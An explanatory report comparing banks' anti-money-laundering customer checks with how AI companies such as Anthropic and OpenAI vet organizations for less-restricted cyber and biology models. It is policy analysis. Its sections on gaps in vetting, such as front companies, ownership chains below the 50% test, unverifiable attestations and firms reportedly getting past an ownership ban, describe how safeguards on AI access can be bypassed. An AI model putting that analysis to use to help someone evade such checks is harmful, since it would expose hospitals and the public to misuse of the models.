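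The November proposal covers only the identification and verification of beneficial owners, so US banks would still have to monitor accounts as before. FinCEN dealt with their wider programmes in a separate proposal in April 2026. Under that proposal, banks would have to develop customer risk profiles and monitor accounts to identify and report suspicious transactions, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* adds that they would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Not all of this is new. The April text leaves the existing due diligence requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

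### Why reviews fall behind

High-risk customers account for a much larger share of a bank's reviewing time than of its customers. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 2% of them high-risk. It reviews the high-risk customers every year and the others every five years, the longest intervals the EU Regulation allows. A high-risk review takes eight hours and an ordinary one takes one.

| | High-risk | Other | Total |
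|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviews a year | 2,000 | 19,600 | 21,600 |
| Hours per review | 8 | 1 | |
| Hours a year | 16,000 | 19,600 | 35,600 |
| Share of hours | 45% | 55% | 100% |

If each reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year for this, the bank needs about 24 reviewers. If it has only 90% of the hours it needs, perhaps because two people left and it hasn't replaced them, it will be 3,560 hours short each year. The consequences depend on which reviews it postpones.

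If the bank puts the high-risk reviews first, it will miss 3,560 ordinary ones, or 18% of those due that year. If it puts the ordinary reviews first, it will miss 445 high-risk ones, or 22%. The first choice is better for controlling money laundering. But a manager whose target is the number of completed reviews has a reason to make the second, because a reviewer can review eight salaried employees in the time it takes to review one politician with companies in four countries.

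The number of overdue reviews can also be misleading. Suppose the bank postpones only high-risk reviews and can complete 1,555 of them a year. If staff always take the oldest file first, each customer gets a review about every 15 months. At any time around 445 are overdue, but none by much more than three months. If staff keep choosing the easier files, the same 445 difficult customers may go without a review for years. The backlog is 445 in both cases, so senior managers should also ask how late the oldest review is and who the customer is.

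Small changes in classification affect the workload considerably. If the bank rated 3% of its customers as high-risk instead of 2%, it would need 43,400 hours a year, an increase of 22%. A bank that applies the label too widely, as one did by including British politicians' in-laws and cousins, has less time for the customers who warrant scrutiny.

Tighter deadlines have a similar effect. If this bank had been reviewing its high-risk customers every three years, it would have needed about 24,900 hours. Moving to yearly reviews raises that by 43%. If 3% of all customers also needed a two-hour review each year because of an event, the bank would need another 6,000 hours, and it couldn't schedule those reviews for a quiet month.

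A bank can respond by hiring reviewers, by removing the high-risk label where it no longer fits, or by letting software handle simple cases, such as checking whether a low-risk customer's details still match public records. It can also restrict the accounts of customers whose reviews are late. Restricting accounts protects the bank and gives customers a reason to answer its letters, but it also penalizes those who answered promptly and are waiting for a reviewer, so banks are tempted to allow exceptions.

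In June 2020, the FCA fined the London branch of the German bank Commerzbank £37.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling, for weak controls between October 2012 and September 2017. By March 2017, 1,772 clients were overdue for refreshed checks, and many could keep doing business with the branch under an exceptions process that it did not properly control. The FCA had raised concerns with the branch in 2012, 2015 and 2017, so its managers knew there were problems.

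The fine also covered failures in automated monitoring. In 2015, the branch discovered that its monitoring tool was missing 40 high-risk countries and 1,110 high-risk clients. Good monitoring can make a late review less dangerous, because it may still pick up a change in how a client behaves. Commerzbank could not rely on this for clients whose risk ratings were never entered in the software.

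## How AI companies vet organizations for elevated access

Suppose a hospital's security team finds a flaw in the software that controls its drug pumps. The team wants an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to convince the manufacturer that the flaw is serious. A gang planning to extort the hospital would want the same code. If both ask an AI model to write it, their requests may be identical, so the company that runs the model needs to know who is asking.

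Biology raises a similar problem, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapon maker may both want to know which mutations help a virus spread. Many chatbots won't tell anyone which mutations help COVID spread, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, calls this frustrating but thinks it is right.

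Refusing everyone, however, also hinders defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations its most capable cybersecurity models, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

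AI companies therefore let vetted customers use more of a model's abilities by offering them less restricted versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2 but only vetted organizations can buy Claude Mythos 5.2, although both are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### From renting chips to using models

The idea of applying banks' customer checks to AI began with computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. They credited Microsoft with proposing such checks earlier. US export controls already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim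 preferred checks to a ban on renting, partly because a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

The checks Egan and Heim proposed would have applied only to customers using about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. The cloud company would have verified the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, asked what the computing was for, and watched for use that didn't fit the answer. It would also have reported high-risk customers to the government. An unclear source of funding was one possible warning sign, and the customer might have had to explain it or lose access. Egan and Heim acknowledged that a customer's stated purpose would be hard to verify, since some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see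 customers' data.

The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report the use of their services for large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal was also meant to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and President Biden's later order on AI.

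The rule does not appear to have become final. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and in June of that year *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described customer checks for large-scale cloud computing as a proposal.

AI companies have since introduced their own checks on the people who use finished models. Egan and Heim wanted to know who was training powerful models and left the use of finished ones outside their scope. The companies' checks suit the hospital example better, because the gang needs only brief access to an existing model and would never reach a threshold based on training.

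### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran two programs for security professionals from April 2026. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program reduced blocking on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic combined them in a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All tiers include the same models but differ in which kinds of work the safeguards allow. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A red team is a group that attacks computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

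| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized test attacks, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
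| Main evidence | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | Proof of experience, accreditation or skill | Authority to test such systems; a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, Anthropic mainly checks the applicant's identity. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

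For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the kind of applicant. A security firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or full membership in FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyberattacks. A recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is also enough. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

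- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's own red team must prove that the company runs a serious security program, for example with a current audit certificate or a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws. The team must also name its leader and show its skill through certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Government teams provide similar evidence of skill but don't need to document a wider security program. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

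Specialized Access is for a small group of organizations, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, so running a power grid isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access. If applicants for either higher tier qualify for a lower one, they receive it while they wait. Anyone Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days.

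### What Anthropic can check and what it takes on trust

Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public register or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Banks follow the same principle when they corroborate a customer's wealth. But for several important requirements, Anthropic relies on attestation, a formal statement that the applicant makes without proof.

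| Requirement | What Anthropic relies on |
|---|---|
| The applicant is who they say they are | Identity documents or business registration |
| The team has the claimed accreditation, certificates or credited discoveries | Mostly public registers and directories |
| The firm has done this work before | Documents from the applicant, often redacted |
| Someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance (in-house and government teams) | Attestation |
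| Staff have passed background checks, use devices the organization controls, and work behind limits on outgoing network traffic (higher tiers) | Attestation |
| The number of users stays within the limit, and login keys are short-lived or switched off | Anthropic's own software, for customers who use its developer console |

The measures in the last row offer the most reliable assurance because they hardly depend on the customer's honesty. If an organization has too many users in the console, all its workspaces lose the additional access until it is back within the limit. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived login keys for Defense Access, because an outsider with a stolen key could use the model as if they were the customer.

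The evidence is strongest on the tester's skill and weakest on whether the client gave permission. A certificate shows that a tester can break into a system, but an attacker can do that too. Anthropic has only the applicant's word that the hospital consented to the test. A redacted test report doesn't confirm consent, because the redactions may hide the name of the client Anthropic would need to call. A client reference is better evidence if Anthropic contacts the client.

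Proof of skill still has some value because a record of credited discoveries takes years to build, so an applicant with one has more to lose. Anthropic can also name a real person or firm if something goes wrong. An attestation may similarly deter a well-known company from lying, since the company would suffer if a false statement became public. It will do little to deter a front company that its owners plan to abandon.

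OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cybersecurity program, that collecting identification and details of professional use is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company uses these checks alongside its other safeguards.

### OpenAI's biology programs

OpenAI has two programs for biologists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the one that covers its mainline models. The applicant must belong to an organization whose mission fits the proposed research and must have authority to apply on its behalf.

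The organization also signs a contract in which it guarantees that its answers are true and promises to report any material change. Giving a false answer or failing to report an outdated one is a material breach. The organization may use the program only for the research in its approved application. On the same form, its representative ticks a box to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for overseeing access. The organization must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

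Another clause requires customers that break the terms to cover the damages and costs that OpenAI owes to others as a result. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. A large drug company would take the clause seriously, but a start-up with €50,000 in the bank couldn't pay for the consequences of an outbreak, so for small customers the clause adds little to the threat of losing access.

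The other program covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Request access* lists three criteria: research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and safety oversight, and tight control over who can use the model. The person applying completes a government ID check and provides basic business information.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and requires further review. Only a limited set of Research organizations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, even though Discovery offers less, probably because it has examined Research customers more closely before admitting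 them.

### When vetting is the main safeguard

A vetting mistake matters more if no other safeguard would catch it. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June 2026, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes trusted access as the "primary safeguard". OpenAI also chose not to use the automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models.

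OpenAI kept other protections in place. It trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. After granting access, it uses automated classifiers and sometimes specialist review to look for misuse, and it can restrict or revoke access. Customers must limit the model to authorized staff with a legitimate need.

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5's biological and chemical capability as High, one level below Critical, the top of its scale. The model answered 53% of questions correctly on a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, while the general model GPT-5.5 answered 44%. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on virology questions, 51% to 54%, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. Its advantage was in general laboratory work more than in virology, though someone making a weapon would need general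 laboratory skills too.

The arrangement makes sense for an honest laboratory, whose ordinary questions about viruses could easily trip an automatic filter. But if OpenAI approves the wrong laboratory, an employee could ask for help with a procedure that looks like routine vaccine work. The model would have no obvious reason to refuse, and no filter would block its answer. OpenAI might notice a suspicious pattern a week later and close the account, but the user would still have the instructions. By contrast, a bank that discovers a launderer can at least freeze the money still in the account.

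### Daybreak and other companies' programs

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

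These figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure how often a model responds, not how much damage the response could do. Even so, the gap is so large that approval for Red clearly matters far more than approval for Blue. OpenAI has since begun requiring Red customers to get separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, while approved businesses can get Red. OpenAI bases its decisions on identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

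OpenAI's factors are much vaguer than Anthropic's list of evidence for Red Team Access. Both honest and dishonest firms can read Anthropic's list and know what to prepare. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to reject an applicant who has the right documents but seems suspicious, but it also makes it easier to make inconsistent decisions that nobody outside the company can detect.

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which biologists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Google appears to restrict access in a similar way for cybersecurity. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models whose most cyber-capable configurations require a separate access tier. Futurum is an analyst firm, so this is weaker evidence than published program rules would be.

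### A contract in place of a legal duty

Banks vet customers because the law requires it, and a supervisor can fine them for poor checks even if the customer deceived them. In the AI programs, most of the obligations fall on the customer, which promises the company that it will tell the truth, protect its accounts and stay within its approved uses. The company decides what to do if the customer breaks these promises.

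Under these terms, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter sent in September 2026 under the earlier version of the program, allowed only the uses the customer had described and reserved a similar right. OpenAI's biology terms go further and let OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including ending access without a refund.

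If Anthropic approved a front company after a careless review, the customer would have broken its contract by lying, but Anthropic would probably have broken no rule about how to vet customers. It could still face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Sanctions and export controls apply to AI companies as they do to other American businesses, but these laws restrict dealings with particular people, countries and technologies. They don't specify how a company should judge whether an unknown security firm is honest.

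No law appears to require AI companies to vet customers for elevated access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, does not seem to require it either. The Accord is voluntary, and the first deadlines that Reuters reported in December 2026 concern internal safety teams and outside auditors. Those auditors might choose to examine customer vetting, but that would not oblige companies to do it well.

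The history of American banking suggests that even a legal duty can have little effect until somebody enforces it. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a single penalty of $500,000 against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

AI companies may have a stronger motive of their own to vet customers carefully than those banks did. Few customers would have left a bank over an unfiled report, whereas an attack on a hospital using a company's least restricted model would be a disaster for that company. But this motive is weaker if the company doesn't expect anyone to trace the harm back to its model, or if the attacker could have used any of several models.

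### Who is left out

Independent researchers lose the most under the present rules. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access and OpenAI limits them to Blue, apart from a few existing exceptions. A researcher working alone can get help confirming that a flaw exists, but Anthropic places exploit development in a tier open only to organizations. One reason is that an organization can supervise its staff and run background checks. The restriction is still awkward, because independent researchers find some of the flaws that companies later fix, and the CVE credits that help a firm qualify for Red Team Access can also go to individuals.

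Small firms can have trouble qualifying because they are too new or have too few certified staff. Suppose two experienced testers founded a company eight months ago, and it has no accreditation or credited discoveries. Under Anthropic's rules, they would have to wait another four months for Red Team Access, however good their certificates. A tester who runs a firm alone couldn't qualify through certificates at all, because that route requires two certified people. Either firm could qualify sooner by finding a flaw and having it credited to the business. Both could also apply for Daybreak Red, but they couldn't judge their chances from the factors OpenAI has published.

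The first participants in OpenAI's program were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 in April, eight of them banks or investment firms such as JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and the rest mainly technology and security companies. Starting with them is defensible, since a flaw in a large bank's systems can affect millions of people and such companies are easy to identify. But it also gave some of the world's best-defended organizations a head start over the hospital.

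Applicants outside the United States have fewer routes. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities, so a virologist in São Paulo would need a university with an eligible Enterprise or Business agreement. Governments can narrow access further. When the US lifted export controls on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

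Anthropic has extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, and it states in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intends future expansions to include overseas organizations as well. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for using its models, with smaller security teams in mind, and Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits help teams that can't afford the models, but a team still needs the company's approval to use them.

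Anthropic's better answer is to share the model's results without giving access to the model itself. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower when users receive only a particular output, such as a patch. Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it for an exploit. This would give the hospital most of what it needs if it wrote its own software. It doesn't help the independent researcher, whose work largely involves questions that no product was built to answer.

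A more basic objection is that private companies set the criteria for which defenders get the best tools first, and they may favor applicants who are also valuable customers. According to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, OpenAI's answer is that objective identity checks allow broad access and avoid arbitrary gatekeeping, and the company was expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

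Identity checks are fairly objective because they establish facts, such as whether a passport is genuine. Whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is a matter of opinion, and a large company will nearly always look better on that measure than a two-person team. Anthropic's published list of criteria is easier to defend, but Anthropic can still refuse a firm that meets them, and its rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

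## Checking an organization's money, owners and controls before granting AI access

Anthropic asks applicants for its Cyber Verification Program about their skills, their work and their security, but its list of evidence doesn't cover where their money came from. None of OpenAI's three published criteria for GPT-Rosalind concerns money either. A bank that rated the same security firm or laboratory as higher-risk might ask for years of accounts and an explanation of how its owners became rich.

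The AI companies are mostly right not to ask about the source of a customer's wealth. A bank asks because the money may come from a crime, whereas an AI company is worried about future harm, such as an attack on a hospital. An attacker could pay for the model with a salary or an inheritance, so proof of lawful wealth is weak evidence about how a customer will use the model.

The sums of money involved also differ. A money launderer needs a bank because he has a large sum to hide, and its size gives the bank something to investigate. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model may need only enough money for a subscription and some usage fees.

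Suppose 1,000 organizations apply for elevated access and ten plan to misuse it. If 90% of the honest applicants and eight of the ten dishonest ones can document lawful funding, a funding check would turn away 99 honest applicants and only two dishonest ones. The dishonest share would fall from 1% of applicants to 0.9% of those who pass. A check on whether applicants do the work they describe might also turn away 99 honest applicants but stop seven of the ten dishonest ones, which would reduce the share to 0.3%. Nobody has published real figures, but a funding check could easily perform this badly, because a hostile state can give its front company tidier accounts than most start-ups have.

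### What owners and funders can reveal

Money is more useful as a clue to who is behind an applicant. For example, a testing firm might have three employees, a plain website and no client willing to give a reference, and earn all its income from one consulting contract with a company abroad. That is legal, and the contract may be genuine, but the AI company now knows to look up the foreign company. If that company belongs to a military research institute, the institute may be behind the applicant.

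Sanctions checks need the same information. A search for the applicant's own name won't reveal that a sanctioned businessman owns the organization through a holding company.

A change of ownership can also undermine good evidence of a track record. If a state-backed buyer acquired a small firm with a testing accreditation, the accreditation would still be genuine, but different people would control the firm. Banks look for such changes when they assess other banks. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022) tell them to find out about recent material changes in ownership as well as who the owners are.

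Ownership matters more than wealth here because an owner can decide what a company does next. A check designed around this could be short. The applicant would name the people who ultimately own or control it, whoever provides most of its money, and anyone else paying for the particular project. A public university could answer in two lines. The AI company would ask for documents only if an answer was unclear or didn't fit the applicant's size. It would have no reason to ask how a founder paid for personal purchases such as a house.

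### Anthropic's rule on majority ownership

Anthropic has applied an ownership rule to all its customers since September 2025. The rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bars organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. It applies wherever the organization operates and covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. An observer quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, reports that it could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

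Anthropic already barred customers in these places, but companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the company would find this hard to resist wherever it operates and whatever its staff want. So the rule depends on who could compel the subsidiary to act, even if everyone who works there is honest.

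The 50% test can miss control held through a chain of companies. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company an indirect stake of 36%, which is below the threshold. But it can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the Dublin firm. The rule's wider wording on control should cover this case, as well as a minority shareholder with the right to appoint most of the directors. To apply that wording, Anthropic would need to see the whole chain of ownership and perhaps the shareholders' agreements.

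The rule also covers owners, so it could miss a sponsor that holds no shares. A local citizen might own all of the three-person testing firm while its one foreign client pays for everything. This gap is the best reason to ask about funding as well.

Anthropic's approach resembles de-risking, which FATF discourages in banking. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) defines de-risking as ending or restricting relationships with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risks instead of managing them. FATF worries that this pushes payments into less regulated channels. Anthropic's rule likewise shuts out an honest engineer at a Chinese-owned game studio in Dublin, who may turn to another company's model.

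Anthropic would reply that it can't manage this risk customer by customer, since even a well-run subsidiary has to obey its parent. That argument is reasonable for a model that can write exploits but weaker for one that drafts marketing emails, and the rule covers both. Anthropic also argues on commercial grounds that these companies could use its models to improve their own and compete with American and allied firms. Still, an ownership test is narrower than a nationality test like the US order of June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

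Ownership rules can do little about fraudulent accounts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes reports that firms covered by the ban still gained access, after which Anthropic tightened enforcement.

### What the business checks cover

An AI company can apply an ownership rule only if it knows who the owners are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists registration details and photo ID among the things an organization has to provide, but not information about its owners or funding. Anthropic states that it asks for the minimum it needs to verify identity. This is good for privacy, but confirming that a company exists doesn't show who controls it. Staff could use the registration number to look up shareholders in a public register, but in many countries they would find only the name of a holding company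 based elsewhere.

OpenAI puts GPT-Rosalind applicants outside government through business verification and compliance screening, in addition to its broader review of each applicant. According to OpenAI, these checks help confirm that applicants are authentic and reduce the risk of giving access to actors who are fraudulent, "insufficiently attributable" or otherwise unsuitable. An organization is insufficiently attributable if OpenAI can't tell which real people are responsible for what it does.

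OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, its general guide to these checks, goes somewhat further than Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask for a tax number, official business documents, and information about the organization's activities, and it may compare the answers with registration or tax records. Each person can verify only one organization, which makes it harder for someone to front several companies. The guide also mentions "compliance or risk screening" without explaining what OpenAI looks for. Such screening normally includes sanctions lists and may well extend to owners.

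They can't find out afterwards either. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give further details about a particular decision. A small laboratory whose name appears differently in two official registers might fail verification without learning why.

OpenAI has a separate route for government applicants to GPT-Rosalind, limited to selected bodies working on approved purposes such as biodefence and public health. A separate route makes sense because a health ministry has no shareholders to investigate. OpenAI instead has to decide whether it trusts the government and the particular agency.

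### Why a full wealth check would do little good

An AI company would learn very little about most applicants by investigating their wealth as thoroughly as a private bank does. A university laboratory can produce a grant letter, and a start-up can produce its investment agreement and a bank statement showing that €4 million arrived. These are strong documents, but they show only that somebody funded the organization lawfully. The research council that awarded the grant judged the science and probably never considered what one member of the team might do with a less restricted model.

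To go back further, the AI company would have to ask how the start-up's investors became rich. A venture capital fund might have 80 investors of its own, including pension funds with a million members each. At some point in that chain, the questions would no longer be relevant to the application.

Checking an organization can also miss a dangerous individual who works there. A vaccine institute with a €200 million endowment can employ a scientist who wants to hurt people. The institute would pass any test of wealth, and its reputation would make her requests look more credible. Only the institute's own controls on its staff have much chance of catching her.

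A wealth check would also be hardest on the applicants who already struggle to qualify. A large security company already has audited accounts. Two testers who started a firm with their savings and a loan from an aunt would have to assemble personal tax returns and explain the loan. They are no more likely than the large company to attack a hospital, but they may give up and use another model.

An AI company may have good reason to ask more when a firm's answers to the short ownership questions don't make sense. If the firm has no visible clients but can pay six testers, the company should ask who is funding it and refuse access if it gets no believable answer. The purpose is to identify a sponsor, so the questions can stop once the sponsor is known and acceptable.

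### A closer parallel: one bank assessing another

Banks have to decide whether to trust other banks, and this is a better model for vetting organizations than a private bank examining a rich client. A small bank in Ghana, for instance, may not be able to make payments in euros itself, so it opens an account with a large bank in Frankfurt, which makes the payments on its behalf. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the Frankfurt bank is the correspondent and the Ghanaian bank is the respondent.

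The Frankfurt bank has never met the respondent's thousands of customers, any of whom may be laundering money through the account. It can't vet them all, and FATF states that it has no duty to, but it must judge whether the respondent vets them properly. An AI company is in a similar position when it approves a laboratory or a security firm. The approved organization chooses which employees may use the model, and most of the protection depends on how well it chooses and supervises them.

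FATF's Recommendation 13 requires the correspondent in a cross-border relationship to do more than the ordinary checks. It must gather enough information to understand the respondent's business, its reputation and the quality of its supervision, including whether the authorities have investigated the respondent or acted against it for money laundering. It must also assess the respondent's controls and get senior management approval.

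Source of wealth is a small part of this kind of vetting. The Wolfsberg Group expects a correspondent to look into the wealth and background of people with significant controlling interests, as far as inquiries and public sources allow, but most of the work concerns how the respondent is run.

The table matches the main parts of this assessment with the AI programs' requirements.

| What a correspondent examines | Nearest equivalent in the AI programs | What the AI company relies on |
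|---|---|---|
| Who owns and controls the respondent | Anthropic's ownership ban; OpenAI's compliance screening | Registration details; neither company lists owners among the details it asks for |
| Its business and customers | A description of the work, and for Anthropic's Red Team Access a professional track record | Public registers for credentials; the applicant's own documents for past work |
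| Its reputation and supervision | Accreditation, membership of FIRST or a credited discovery (Anthropic) | Public registers; no equivalent of a bank supervisor |
| Its controls | Secure logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic and background checks (Anthropic's higher tiers); insider-risk controls (OpenAI's biology programs) | Mostly attestation |
| Independent audit of those controls | A security certificate or audit report, as one of several options for in-house red teams (Anthropic) | The outside auditor |

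The first row matters because Recommendation 13 also forbids dealings with shell banks. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and doesn't belong to a properly supervised group. A local agent or a few junior employees aren't enough, since FATF requires "meaningful mind and management" in the country. An AI company could require the same of an applicant. A registration number and a rented address show that a company exists, but a video call with the people who run it would better show whether anyone there does the work.

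The biggest difference between the two fields is supervision. A respondent bank has a licence, inspectors visit it, and the correspondent bank can look up whether it has been fined. A testing firm usually has no comparable supervision, so if its controls fail quietly, Anthropic will have no official report to read. Accreditation provides some oversight, because the accrediting body can withdraw it, but a credit for finding a software flaw involves no continuing oversight. The AI company therefore has to examine a firm's controls more closely than a correspondent bank would, though it currently seems to examine them less closely.

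### Testing an applicant's controls

For its biology program, OpenAI sensibly requires basic insider-risk controls, such as periodic access reviews, separation of duties and, where appropriate, background checks. In an access review, somebody checks the list of users and removes those who no longer need the model, such as a researcher who has moved to another project but can still log in. Separation of duties means, for example, that the employee who grants access can't also use it without anyone noticing. Background checks may reveal a past conviction or a false CV, but they won't identify someone with a clean record who becomes dangerous later.

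Anthropic requires organizations in its two higher tiers to attest to background checks, without OpenAI's qualification. It also requires logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving away a password. Specialized Access adds managed devices with protection against malicious software. These technical requirements address the danger that a thief could use an honest customer's account, which correspondent banks worry about less.

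Attestation is the weak part of these checks, because every organization believes it supervises its staff and an administrator can attest in good faith to a policy that nobody follows. FATF expects a correspondent bank to confirm at least that the respondent bank's controls are subject to independent audit. For a higher-risk respondent, the correspondent should go deeper, possibly by reading the audit, interviewing compliance officers, commissioning an outside review or visiting. The Wolfsberg Group goes further on visits, saying that a representative should normally visit the respondent's premises before the relationship starts or reasonably soon afterwards.

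Visiting every applicant would be far too expensive for an AI company, but asking for a record of a control in use costs little. An applicant that claims to review access every quarter can send its last review, showing the date and how many people it removed. OpenAI requires a named person to be responsible for insider threats, so its staff could call that person and ask who last lost access and why. A person who does the job can answer in a minute, but one the administrator listed on the form without telling them probably can't.

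Audit reports also help, within limits. Anthropic accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, two common forms of outside security assessment, as evidence that a company's own red team belongs to a serious security program. An audit may cover the head office's computers but leave out the laboratory or testing team that will use the model, so the reviewer should check which parts of the organization it covered. Audits also cost money, and requiring one from every applicant would again exclude the two-person firm, so records and a telephone call are a fairer test for small applicants.

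If an applicant's controls are poor, an AI company can ask it to fix them or limit its access instead of refusing it. The Wolfsberg Group advises banks to avoid a respondent with inadequate controls unless it satisfies them that it will fix the problems. OpenAI reserves the right to narrow GPT-Rosalind customers' access or make them fix weaknesses in their security or governance. If an otherwise good applicant wants access for 25 users but lacks a control, an AI company could approve five users now and the other 20 once the control is in place.

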